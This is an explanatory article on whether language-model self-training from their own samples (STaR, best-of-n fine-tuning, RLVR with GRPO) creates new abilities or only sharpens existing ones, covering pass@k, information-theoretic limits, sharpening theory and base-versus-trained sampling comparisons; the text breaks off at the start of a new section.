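# Does self-improvement from a model's own samples create new abilities or only sharpen existing ones

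## How models learn from their own samples, and what would count as a new ability

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore get a maths problem right on one attempt and wrong on another. Developers use this randomness to train the model: they let it answer each problem several times, identify the good answers, adjust the model to make similar answers more likely, and repeat. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the version with automatic checking as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

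The model trains only on answers it produced itself. A higher score afterwards could mean that it has learned to do something new, or only that it now does more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers disagree about both the evidence and what "new" means.

A sample is one complete answer to a given problem, including the reasoning, drawn at random from a model. The base model is the model before the self-training under study. It may be a raw pretrained model or one that developers had already tuned. The difference matters because a tuned model may already have learned a good deal from other sources.

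### The loop

In each round of self-training, the model generates one or more samples for each problem in a set, and a verifier decides which samples are correct. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the usual verification methods: comparing the final answer with an answer key, running generated code against unit tests, and checking simple constraints such as format. Training then changes the model's parameters to make the accepted samples more probable, and the updated model generates the samples for the next round.

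This kind of training is appealing because nobody has to show the model how to solve a problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to it, describes the approach as checking the result and not the steps that led to it. For example, a patch to a program either passes its tests or fails, regardless of who wrote it or how.

A version of this idea, called expert iteration, predates chatbots. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used it to train a neural network to play the board game Hex. The network, the "apprentice", suggests moves quickly. A slow tree search, the "expert", uses those suggestions to guide it through thousands of continuations from a position, and finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then trains to imitate the search, which makes the next search stronger. The system started with no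 knowledge of good play and eventually beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the loop to language models. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ten worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They kept only the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, trained the original model on it, and used the newly trained model to generate the next batch.

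This loop stalls because a problem that the model fails to solve adds nothing to the training data. Once the model has learned from the problems it can solve, it has no way to learn from the others. The lack of a learning signal on problems where none of the model's samples succeeds is called the exploration bottleneck, and it comes up throughout the debate. Zelikman and colleagues got around it with a method they called rationalization, in which they showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then trained the model on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt. Using both the loop and rationalization, the model reached 72.5% on the benchmark, against 73.0% for a conventionally trained model thirty times its size.

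In Hex, the tree search does the exploring, and it can find strong moves far from anything the network would have played. In the plain language-model loop, the "expert" is the model itself, sampled and then filtered, so any exploration comes from the randomness of the model's own sampling.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simpler of the two main forms of the loop is fine-tuning on best-of-n samples, which means drawing n samples for each problem, keeping the one that scores highest, and discarding the rest. Fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate the kept answers by raising their log-probability token by token, just as it would if a human expert had written them.

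Developers can draw all the samples once, from the starting model, or keep drawing fresh ones as the model changes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a family of language models for mathematics from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared the two methods on a small model. They performed about equally early in training, when the model had changed little, but fresh samples gave clearly better results later.

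### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The second form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), also uses the failures. It raises the probability of samples the verifier accepts and lowers the probability of those it rejects. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took an existing method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and replaced its reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer) with a verification function. In the simplest case, a correct sample gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The training objective is to maximise the average reward, often minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

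Most RLVR runs have used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its central quantity is the advantage, a number attached to each sample that sets how strongly, and in which direction, training pushes on it. GRPO draws a group of samples for one problem and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

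Suppose a group has eight samples and one of them is correct. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.33. The correct sample gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125 / 0.33, or about −0.38. (The standard deviation here divides by the group size, the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); dividing by one less gives +2.47 and −0.35.) Training therefore pushes the correct sample up much more strongly than it pushes each wrong one down.

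If four of the eight are correct, the values are +1 and −1. If seven are correct, they are about +0.38 for each success and −2.65 for the one failure. Under Mroueh's general rule, if a fraction p of the samples succeeds, each success gets √((1−p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)), so rare successes get large values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this weighting among the algorithm's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

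Now suppose all eight samples fail. Every reward equals the group mean, so the numerator is zero and every advantage is zero. (The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it.) The model learns nothing from the problem, no matter how many tokens it generated. This more elaborate algorithm therefore has the same exploration bottleneck. The advantages are also zero when all eight samples succeed, but that does no harm.

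In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a sample receives that sample's advantage. If a solution contains a wrong step but happens to end in the right answer, training reinforces the wrong step along with the rest.

### Who judges, and who writes the answers

In the methods described so far, the verifier is separate from the model. An answer key or test suite contains facts that the model may not have, and each verdict adds a little of that information to the training process.

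In another family of loops, the model judges its own answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies these loops. The score might be the probability the model gives to its answer, another measure of its confidence, or a verdict it writes when asked to act as judge. Training can again be either fine-tuning on the samples with the highest scores or reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. It is a little strange that this helps, because no new information enters the loop, and the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, rules out creating any from nothing. Huang and colleagues point to the common observation that models recognise good answers more reliably than they produce them. Self-training can then use that judgement to improve the model's first attempt.

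They call the process sharpening, by which they mean making a model more likely to give answers it already rates highly. In the wider debate, the term also covers methods that use outside verifiers. There it means making good answers the model could already produce more likely, without enabling it to solve new problems.

Distillation is training a model on answers written by a different, usually stronger, model. It can look identical to fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, with the same loss function and the same kind of text, but the answers can contain methods that the student would never have found on its own. For this reason, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the usual contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning distracts from what matters, which is where the candidate answers came from and what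 information the scoring added.

This seems right, and it makes some experiments harder to interpret than they seem. For example, the main case in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is a long RLVR run that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on the output of a much larger one. Relative to that starting point, anything the small model learned from the larger one counts as an old ability.

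### Measuring success: pass@1 and pass@k

The standard measure of a model's everyday performance is pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, again averaged over problems. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1−p)^k, so for that problem

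pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

Suppose a model has a probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem in one sample. Its pass@1 is 1%, so by the usual standard it can't do the problem. With 256 samples, the chance of at least one success is about 92%, but a training run that draws eight samples has only about an 8% chance of seeing one. When every sample fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 64 samples per question, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, the chance of at least one success rises to about 47%. A problem that the model usually solves at least once in hundreds of evaluation samples may therefore contribute almost nothing to training that draws only a few.

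Pass@k became a standard metric through Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. They also worked out how to estimate the number properly. The obvious way is to measure the success rate in a batch of samples and plug it into the formula above, but this comes out too low on average. Their estimator draws n samples, with n at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

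1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain only failures. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs and three consist of failures, so the estimate is 50%. Plugging in p = 0.25 gives about 44%, because that formula in effect allows the same failed sample to be drawn twice.

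Pass@k assumes there is a way to recognise a correct answer among the samples. With a hundred samples per problem, a further-tuned version of Codex produced at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, the figure fell to 44.5%, which is closer to what a user without unit tests could get. The debate about new abilities mostly concerns the higher figure, which measures whether correct answers appear among the samples at all. Coverage is how much probability a model gives to correct answers across a set of problems, and researchers measure it in practice by pass@k at large k.

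Since both measures are averages, they can also move in opposite directions. One model might solve each problem in a test on 10% of attempts, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but at k = 50 the first scores above 99% and the second still scores 10%. Training that turned the first model into something like the second, but with a pass@1 a few points higher, would look like progress on any ordinary leaderboard despite the large drop in pass@50.

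### Three meanings of "new ability"

In the strictest sense, an ability is new if the model now gives an answer that previously had a probability of exactly zero. This definition is close to useless, because the softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. As Wu and colleagues note, every finite answer that the generation rules permit therefore has a probability above zero too. That includes every proof, correct or wrong, that fits the permitted length. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution if k, the number of sampled answers, were astronomically large. Sampling software often does set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, but users can undo this by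 changing a setting. By this standard, no training method has ever given a language model a new ability, so people who argue about new abilities must mean something else.

A more practical definition of a new ability is that a problem was not reachable before training and is reachable afterwards. A problem is reachable if the model solves it at least once within a stated number of samples and a stated answer length. Several groups use similar definitions, all relative to a budget: Li and Liu write of "accessible support", Wu and colleagues of "empirical support", and Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, of "effective full-solution support".

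However, the answer depends on how many samples are drawn. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, 128 samples will include a correct solution about 1% of the time, and 16,384 samples about 81% of the time. Published studies have used both sample sizes. The answer also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred. After 128 failures on a problem, a true success rate of 2% is still consistent with the data at the 95% confidence level. Qu states explicitly that finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

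Self-improvement isn't all sharpening just because a model could eventually sample any solution. A solution that appears once in five tries and one that appears once in 100,000 may both be "already in the model", but the second is too rare to use, and a training run that draws eight samples per problem would almost never find it. A method that reliably made such solutions common enough to use would matter a great deal, whether or not we called the result a new ability. A definition of "new ability" therefore has to specify how many samples the model is allowed.

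In the remaining sense, a new ability is a newly acquired procedure that works on problems unlike those the model trained on. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, treat this as a separate test from reachability. In one of their task families, the model writes programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a container. A mild form of transfer means handling tighter containers and more frequent collisions than in training. A harder form is combining skills, as when a model trained separately on rotating containers and rotating objects must handle both at once. The hardest form requires a different idea, such as noticing that special starting conditions make the motion perfectly periodic.

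Pass@k alone does not show whether a model has gained a new ability. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. They drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and tracked which tree shapes the model could handle, including shapes absent from training. Two models with the same pass@k could differ completely in which shapes they could handle.

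Reach and transfer can each occur without the other. A model might memorise the solution to one hard problem, which makes that problem reachable but teaches nothing general. Or suppose the base model solves each number puzzle once in 500 tries by luck, and the trained model solves nine in ten, including puzzles with unfamiliar tree shapes. If we allow a few thousand samples per puzzle, the base model could already reach them all, but it would be odd to say that training taught the model nothing. Qu adds that a model may carry out every step of a solution when asked for the steps one at a time, yet never combine them on its own. Whether training teaches it to do so is a factual question, but whether that counts as a new ability or a rearrangement of old ones is partly a matter of taste.

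Whether self-training creates new abilities therefore depends on what "new ability" means, and some of the published disagreement comes from researchers testing different meanings. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning, relying mainly on reachability and on the finding that base models overtake their trained versions at large k. Sun and colleagues test both reachability and transfer, on puzzles they designed to be unfamiliar, and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Later sections state which meaning each study tests.

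## What the mathematics allows

Under the data-processing inequality, discussed earlier, no computation on a set of data can add information about whatever produced the data. Software can make a blurred photograph of a number plate easier to read, but it can't recover a digit that the blur erased. The inequality therefore seems to show, without any experiment, that a model can't gain anything by training only on its own output.

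Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, set out the argument formally. Let X be the truth about a task, such as which answers are correct, and let Z_t be the model after t rounds of self-training. The model writes its own training data, and training on those data produces Z_(t+1). If nothing else enters the loop, the new model depends on the truth only through the old one, so

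I(X; Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that the model carries about the truth. Random sampling doesn't change this, because random numbers carry no information about which answers are correct. In practice Li and colleagues expect each round to lose a little, and they give an example from their own work. They trained a model to judge whether replies met a user's requirements, which it had to infer for itself, and then retrained it repeatedly on its own judgements. The replies stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly everything.

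The inequality is a theorem, so any objection has to concern what it measures. It ignores the computation needed to extract information. By this accounting, anyone who knows the rules of chess already has all the information about the best opening move, because the rules determine it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games and self-play, without human data. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so the classical theories imply that its large network learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026),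 which is sceptical of self-improvement, accepts that more computation can make a fixed stock of information more accessible.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues built their theory of self-improvement on this gap between having information and being able to use it. A language model picks one token at a time, and its most probable complete answer can be hard to find that way. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. After A, it divides its probability evenly among ten continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After B, it continues the same way 90% of the time, which gives one answer a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, starts with A and ends with a 6% answer.

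Finding a model's most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is guaranteed to do it quickly, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. The model in the example can therefore write ten answers, compare their probabilities and keep the highest, which finds the 36% answer about 99% of the time. Training on the result then lets the model find that answer in one sample instead of ten, without any information from outside the model.

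The formal definition of sharpening uses the model's own log-probability as the score. Let y*(x) be the base model's most probable answer to a prompt x. A trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. This definition does not depend on whether y*(x) is correct. If y*(x) is wrong, sharpening makes the model give that wrong answer more reliably, so the method helps only where probable answers tend to be good. Huang and colleagues checked this on several small models and found that correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones.

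One way to sharpen a model is to draw n answers to each prompt, keep the one to which the model assigns the highest log-probability, and fine-tune on the answers kept. Another is to use reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise the average log-probability that the base model assigns to the answers, minus a penalty, of weight β, for drifting from the base model. The exact solution to the RL problem raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to one. If three answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, β = 1 squares the probabilities and gives about 66%, 24% and 11% after rescaling. With β = 0.25, the most likely answer reaches 92%. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this "power distribution" to connect self-rewarded training with methods that sample from the sharpened distribution directly.

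Both versions depend on coverage, measured here for the most probable answer rather than the correct one. The coverage coefficient is the average over prompts of 1/π(y*(x)), where y*(x) is the base model's most probable answer to prompt x and π(y*(x)) is the probability of that answer. For a single prompt, 1/π(y*(x)) is the average number of samples needed to see that answer once. Prompts on which even the most probable answer is unlikely dominate the average. If that answer has a probability of one in a million on just 1% of prompts, the coefficient is at least 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some families of models, any method that only draws samples and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to this coefficient. The SFT version comes close to that minimum. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a later analysis of repeated self-rewarding,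 proves a similar bound using a case constructed to be difficult, in which most prompts give the algorithm no information and each of the rest has a label that takes many samples to identify.

The RL version can avoid depending on coverage if it explores. Huang and colleagues add a bonus for trying informative answers, even if the base model rarely produces them. The number of samples needed then depends on how far the result for one answer carries over to others. In their example, a simple model with d adjustable parameters, the SFT version can need a number of samples exponential in d, while exploration needs only a polynomial number. However, the proof requires a clear margin between the best answer and the runner-up, and it assumes the algorithm can solve its optimisation problem exactly. Huang and colleagues call the example stylised, since anyone who could read the model's parameters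 would only need to rescale them.

Their training experiments used the plainer SFT version. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote 50 answers to each problem and trained on the most probable one. Its accuracy rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding on MATH, a benchmark of difficult maths questions, but by only 2% on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school problems. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. In separate tests without training, drawing more samples sometimes reduced accuracy because short answers tend to score higher but leave less room for reasoning.

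### When checking is easier than answering

Log-probability is a crude measure of answer quality, and most practical loops have the model assess its answers in some other way. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much that assessment improves accuracy. Its generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after they are filtered or reweighted by the model's own scores, minus their accuracy before. When the gap is positive, self-training has better answers to learn from. When it is zero, the scores don't help in choosing among the answers.

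Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models of many sizes and measured the gap, meaning how much accuracy rose when a model filtered its own answers. On trivia questions, the gap for the Qwen-2 family stayed below one percentage point, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know a fact has no easier way to check it. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a filled grid should be much easier than filling it, the 7-billion-parameter model had no gap. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9% of the puzzles, but filtering raised the accuracy of its answers by 17 points. Checking Sudoku evidently takes some skill that the smaller models lacked. On maths problems, when the models were asked for their verdicts in a suitable way, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew steadily with the computing power used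 for pretraining. When the loop was repeated, the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds.

A model can also judge its answers by majority vote, keeping the final answer that comes up most often. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap with this vote as the verifier. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and the number of samples is large. If its errors are spread over many different answers, the vote will almost always be right. If it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote will almost always choose that answer.

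Some newer theories generalise this idea to consistency across questions. If a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one must be wrong, and comparing them reveals this without an answer key. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) requires answers to stay the same when a question changes in ways that don't affect the task. It proves that moving a model to the nearest consistent version reduces a particular measure of average error. Knowing which changes leave the task unaffected is arguably still an outside input. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) interprets several methods that work without feedback, including debate between copies of a model, as searches for the set of answers that is easiest to compress as a whole. It proves that using a pretrained model to measure compressibility optimises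 a lower bound on accuracy in the worst case. As with sharpening, this works to the extent that pretraining has made true answers easier to compress than the alternatives.

### What an outside verdict adds

The data-processing argument changes as soon as the verdicts come from outside the model. If S stands for the verifier's signal, Li and colleagues show that the bound becomes

I(X; Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

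The extra term is the information about the truth that the verifier's signal adds to what the current model already has. When it is positive, the inequality allows improvement but doesn't guarantee it. The verifier also has to stay fixed. If it changes along with the model, as the judge that came to reject everything did, training no longer gets information from outside the loop.

An answer key is an obvious source of that information. A proof checker is a less obvious one, because it is only a short program, and a model that had learned its rules could in principle run the check itself. The checker supplies the result of a computation that the model would perform slowly or unreliably. For a learner with limited computing power, in Finzi and colleagues' sense, that result amounts to information.

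How much can one verdict carry? If a sample succeeds with probability p, a pass or fail carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits. This is the entropy of the verdict, and it reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses it to compare groups of eight samples: a group with four successes carries 1.00 bit per sample, one with two successes 0.81, and one with a single success 0.54. Below that, the value drops quickly.

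| Chance that a sample is correct | Average bits per verdict | Chance of any success in eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99.6% |
| 12.5% | 0.54 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.8% |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 0.0008% |

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares the information in a verdict with that in being shown the right answer, which supplies −log₂ p bits. At p = 0.001 that is about 10 bits, nearly 900 times what the average verdict provides. Patel concludes that reinforcement learning was bound to look like it only brings out latent abilities, because the verdicts carry almost no information wherever the model isn't already fairly good. Self-play in games avoids the problem, since an opponent of similar strength keeps the success rate close to 50%.

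The gap widens as solutions get longer. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that each token of pretraining text supplies at most 16 bits early in training and a few bits later. By that estimate, 10,000 tokens of ordinary text supply tens of thousands of bits, while a 10,000-token solution graded only right or wrong at the end supplies at most one.

But these totals are not a useful limit on what a model can learn. Picking one strategy out of a thousand takes only ten bits, and a strategy can affect every problem the model sees. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, points out that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred steps. Its explanation is that the few bits the model receives all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in ordinary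 text concern the wording of particular sentences. The essay still accepts Patel's main point that training needs a reasonable success rate to start from and can only make changes that take few bits to specify. On this view, the starting success rate matters more than the total number of bits, because a model that almost never succeeds receives almost none.

### One round, then many

Suppose a round of self-training draws n samples for a problem, keeps the best one and trains the model until it reproduces the kept answers exactly. Take any particular answer with probability q. It can only be kept if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is

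1 − (1−q)^n ≤ nq

One round therefore multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n. This holds for every scoring rule, including a perfect verifier. With n = 8, an answer that came up once in 1,000 tries can come up at most eight times in 1,000 after the round.

Now suppose the verifier is perfect, so the round keeps a correct answer whenever there is one. The model's chance of failing the problem goes from 1−p to (1−p)^n, so the new pass@1 equals the old pass@n. A second round raises the failure rate to the power n again, giving (1−p)^(n²), and after T rounds the success rate is

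1 − (1−p)^(n^T)

After T rounds with n samples each, the model's success rate equals the base model's pass@(n^T). If n = 8 and the base model succeeds with probability p = 0.001 per sample, the success rate rises to 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Four rounds draw only 32 samples in this idealised loop, but the base model would need 4,096 samples to match the final success rate. Each round can raise the success rate at most eightfold, but this limit is not very restrictive because the gains compound.

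The limit also applies only to loops that keep one answer from every group, including groups that contain only failures. With unlimited data, a loop that discards failures and trains only on verified successes would reach 100% in a single round. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, but reject it as a description of practice because real training sets are finite. In reinforcement learning, the limit depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 22,000, which would raise the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 96%.

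A model learns from the samples it draws, not from the exact probabilities this arithmetic assumes. Consider a problem with p = 10⁻¹². According to the formula, 14 rounds of eight samples would bring the success rate to about 99%. The first round should raise p to 8 × 10⁻¹², but eight samples will almost certainly all be wrong, and so will a million, because the first success takes a trillion samples on average. A training set without a correct answer is the same whether the true probability was 10⁻¹² or zero, so nothing in it raises that probability and the compounding never starts.

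The limited number of samples already matters at a success probability of p = 0.001, where more than 99% of groups of eight contain no success. The calculation uses exact probabilities, so it leaves out this exploration bottleneck. It is a fair guide at p = 0.001 only if the loop draws thousands of samples for the problem, or trains on many similar problems so that occasional successes on some improve performance on the others.

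### The support argument, and why problems are not separate

A common argument against new abilities is that self-training can't take a model outside the base model's support, the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero, because a model never samples an answer with zero probability and so never gets a reward for it. The best-of-n bound implies the same limit, since n times a probability of zero is still zero.

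For language models, the argument rules out almost nothing, because the softmax gives every answer a probability above zero. An answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is within the support, and 111 ideal rounds with n = 8 would make it likely, but nobody could ever sample it. Training is therefore limited by the number of samples rather than by the exact support. Wu and colleagues accordingly say that training can move correct answers from negligible to observable probability while the nominal support stays the same.

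The support argument and the best-of-n bound also apply to each problem as if it had its own model. But one set of weights produces the answers to every problem, so training on a correct answer to one problem changes the probabilities on all the others. Suppose a hard problem takes four steps, and the base model gets each step right once in 1,000 tries. Its chance of solving the whole problem is (10⁻³)⁴, or 10⁻¹². Now suppose easier problems each use one of those steps, so the model can solve some of them and learn from its successes. If this training makes each step 90% reliable, the chance of solving the hard problem rises to 0.9⁴, about 66%. The training included no solution to the hard problem, and the result doesn't violate the per-problem limits, because they apply only to training on that problem's own samples.

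Because the problems share weights, training on one can also lower the success rate on another. Whether transfer helps or hurts, and by how much, depends on the network and the problems, so the theorems have to make assumptions about it.

### Recent theorems on coverage, exploration and curricula

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish how often an algorithm queries the verifier from how often it samples from the model. They study models that reweight a base model's answers by a linear function of fixed features, roughly like a network in which only the last layer can change. Good exploration can keep the number of verifier queries small even if the base model rarely produces good answers. But the number of samples must still grow with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the penalty for drifting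 from the base model.

This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result that exploration removes the need for coverage, because their result counts only samples and probability evaluations and assumes that the algorithm can solve a hard optimisation problem in between. Foster and colleagues note that nobody knows how to solve the corresponding problem efficiently, even for their simple models. Exploration can therefore reduce the number of verdicts needed, but a weak base model still increases computing time. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) tested a practical form of exploration, which uses the model's internal representations to choose varied answers, and found that it beat random sampling for most pairs of models and tasks. The paper leaves open whether such methods can go beyond sharpening.

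Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a stronger negative result, which they call the base model barrier. If the base model gives the correct answer with a probability α that isn't tiny, a simple form of reinforcement learning can make the model reliable using a number of verdicts that grows roughly as 1/α. If the base model does no better than guessing tokens at random, the number of verdicts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. For example, if an answer has 20 tokens and there are ten possible tokens at each position, random guessing succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ tries.

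The barrier disappears if the verifier checks every step. With a verdict after each token, the number of verdicts needed grows with the length times the number of possible tokens. In this example, that is 200 instead of 10²⁰. In the four-step problem above, checking each step would let the model succeed in about 4,000 tries, or 1,000 per step, instead of a trillion.

The proof assumes a linear model with frozen features, exactly one correct answer per prompt and a margin separating each correct token from the others. Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, which makes success by luck more likely, and real training can change a network's features. The barrier is also a worst-case result. No method could do much better on some sets of problems, but a given set of maths problems needn't be one of them. But the linear model also shares its weights across problems, so shared weights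 alone don't guarantee that easy problems will help with hard ones.

Liu and colleagues study a loop that keeps a model's verified answers and fine-tunes the model on them. The gap between the performance they can guarantee and its ceiling shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers kept. With 10,000 questions, a model that succeeds 4% of the time keeps 400 answers, and one that succeeds 64% of the time keeps 6,400, which makes the gap four times smaller. Better models get more data and improve further, until the guarantee levels off below 100%. If the starting success rate is too low, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

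They then compare training on a fixed mixture of difficulties with moving from easy to hard, and find that the easy-to-hard order has the better guarantee when the gaps in difficulty are moderate, the starting model is good enough, and there are enough samples. The crucial assumption is that the ratio between success rates at neighbouring levels stays within fixed limits throughout training. Suppose the success rate on easy problems is always between two and four times the rate at the next level. If the easy rate is 20%, the harder one is between 5% and 10%. Training that raises the easy rate to 80% must then raise the harder one to between 20% and 40%, even if the model never trained on a harder problem.

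The theorem therefore assumes the transfer from easy to hard and derives its consequences. Liu and colleagues assume this transfer only for models close to the starting point, and their proof compares guaranteed minimums, so the order with the better guarantee need not produce the better model. Their experiments on a graph puzzle and standard maths benchmarks fit the predictions. But if a harder problem needs a step that a model can't learn from any of the easier ones, success on the easier ones can rise to 100% without any improvement on the harder one.

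## Repeated-sampling comparisons of models before and after training

The theorems don't establish how much training on some problems helps with others, so researchers have measured it. The most direct test is to sample many answers to the same problems from a model before and after self-training, and compare pass@k as k grows. If training enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, the trained model should keep a lead even with hundreds of samples from each. If training only sharpened existing abilities, the base model should catch up.

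*DeepSeekMath* reported in 2024 that the gains from training shrank as k, the number of samples per problem, grew, but it tested only one tuned model on two maths benchmarks. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University repeated the comparison across many models and tasks, and most of the later debate is about their results.

### Where the curves cross

Other groups had already released most of the trained models, along with the models they were trained from. In the table, the number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters.

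| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC23, AIME24 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, and for the smaller model HumanEval+ and MBPP+ |
| Maths with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The maths runs started from raw pretrained models. The code and image runs started from models that developers had already tuned, because reinforcement learning on raw models tends to be unstable for those tasks.

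Yue and colleagues gave each pair of models the same prompts, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long (about twice that for the larger code model). They drew 128 samples per problem on most of the maths benchmarks, and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME24, two small sets of competition problems. Leaving out worked examples probably handicaps the base models, which often produce badly formatted or nonsensical text without them.

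The trained models scored higher with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them between tens and hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for high scores on AIME24. These led their base models by nearly 30 points with few samples, but the base models still overtook them with more. The code and image tests showed the same pattern.

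The success rates on individual Minerva problems explain how this can happen. After training, there were more problems that the 7B model solved on almost every attempt, and fewer that it solved only 10% or 20% of the time. But there were also more problems that it never solved, which lowers pass@k at large k.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

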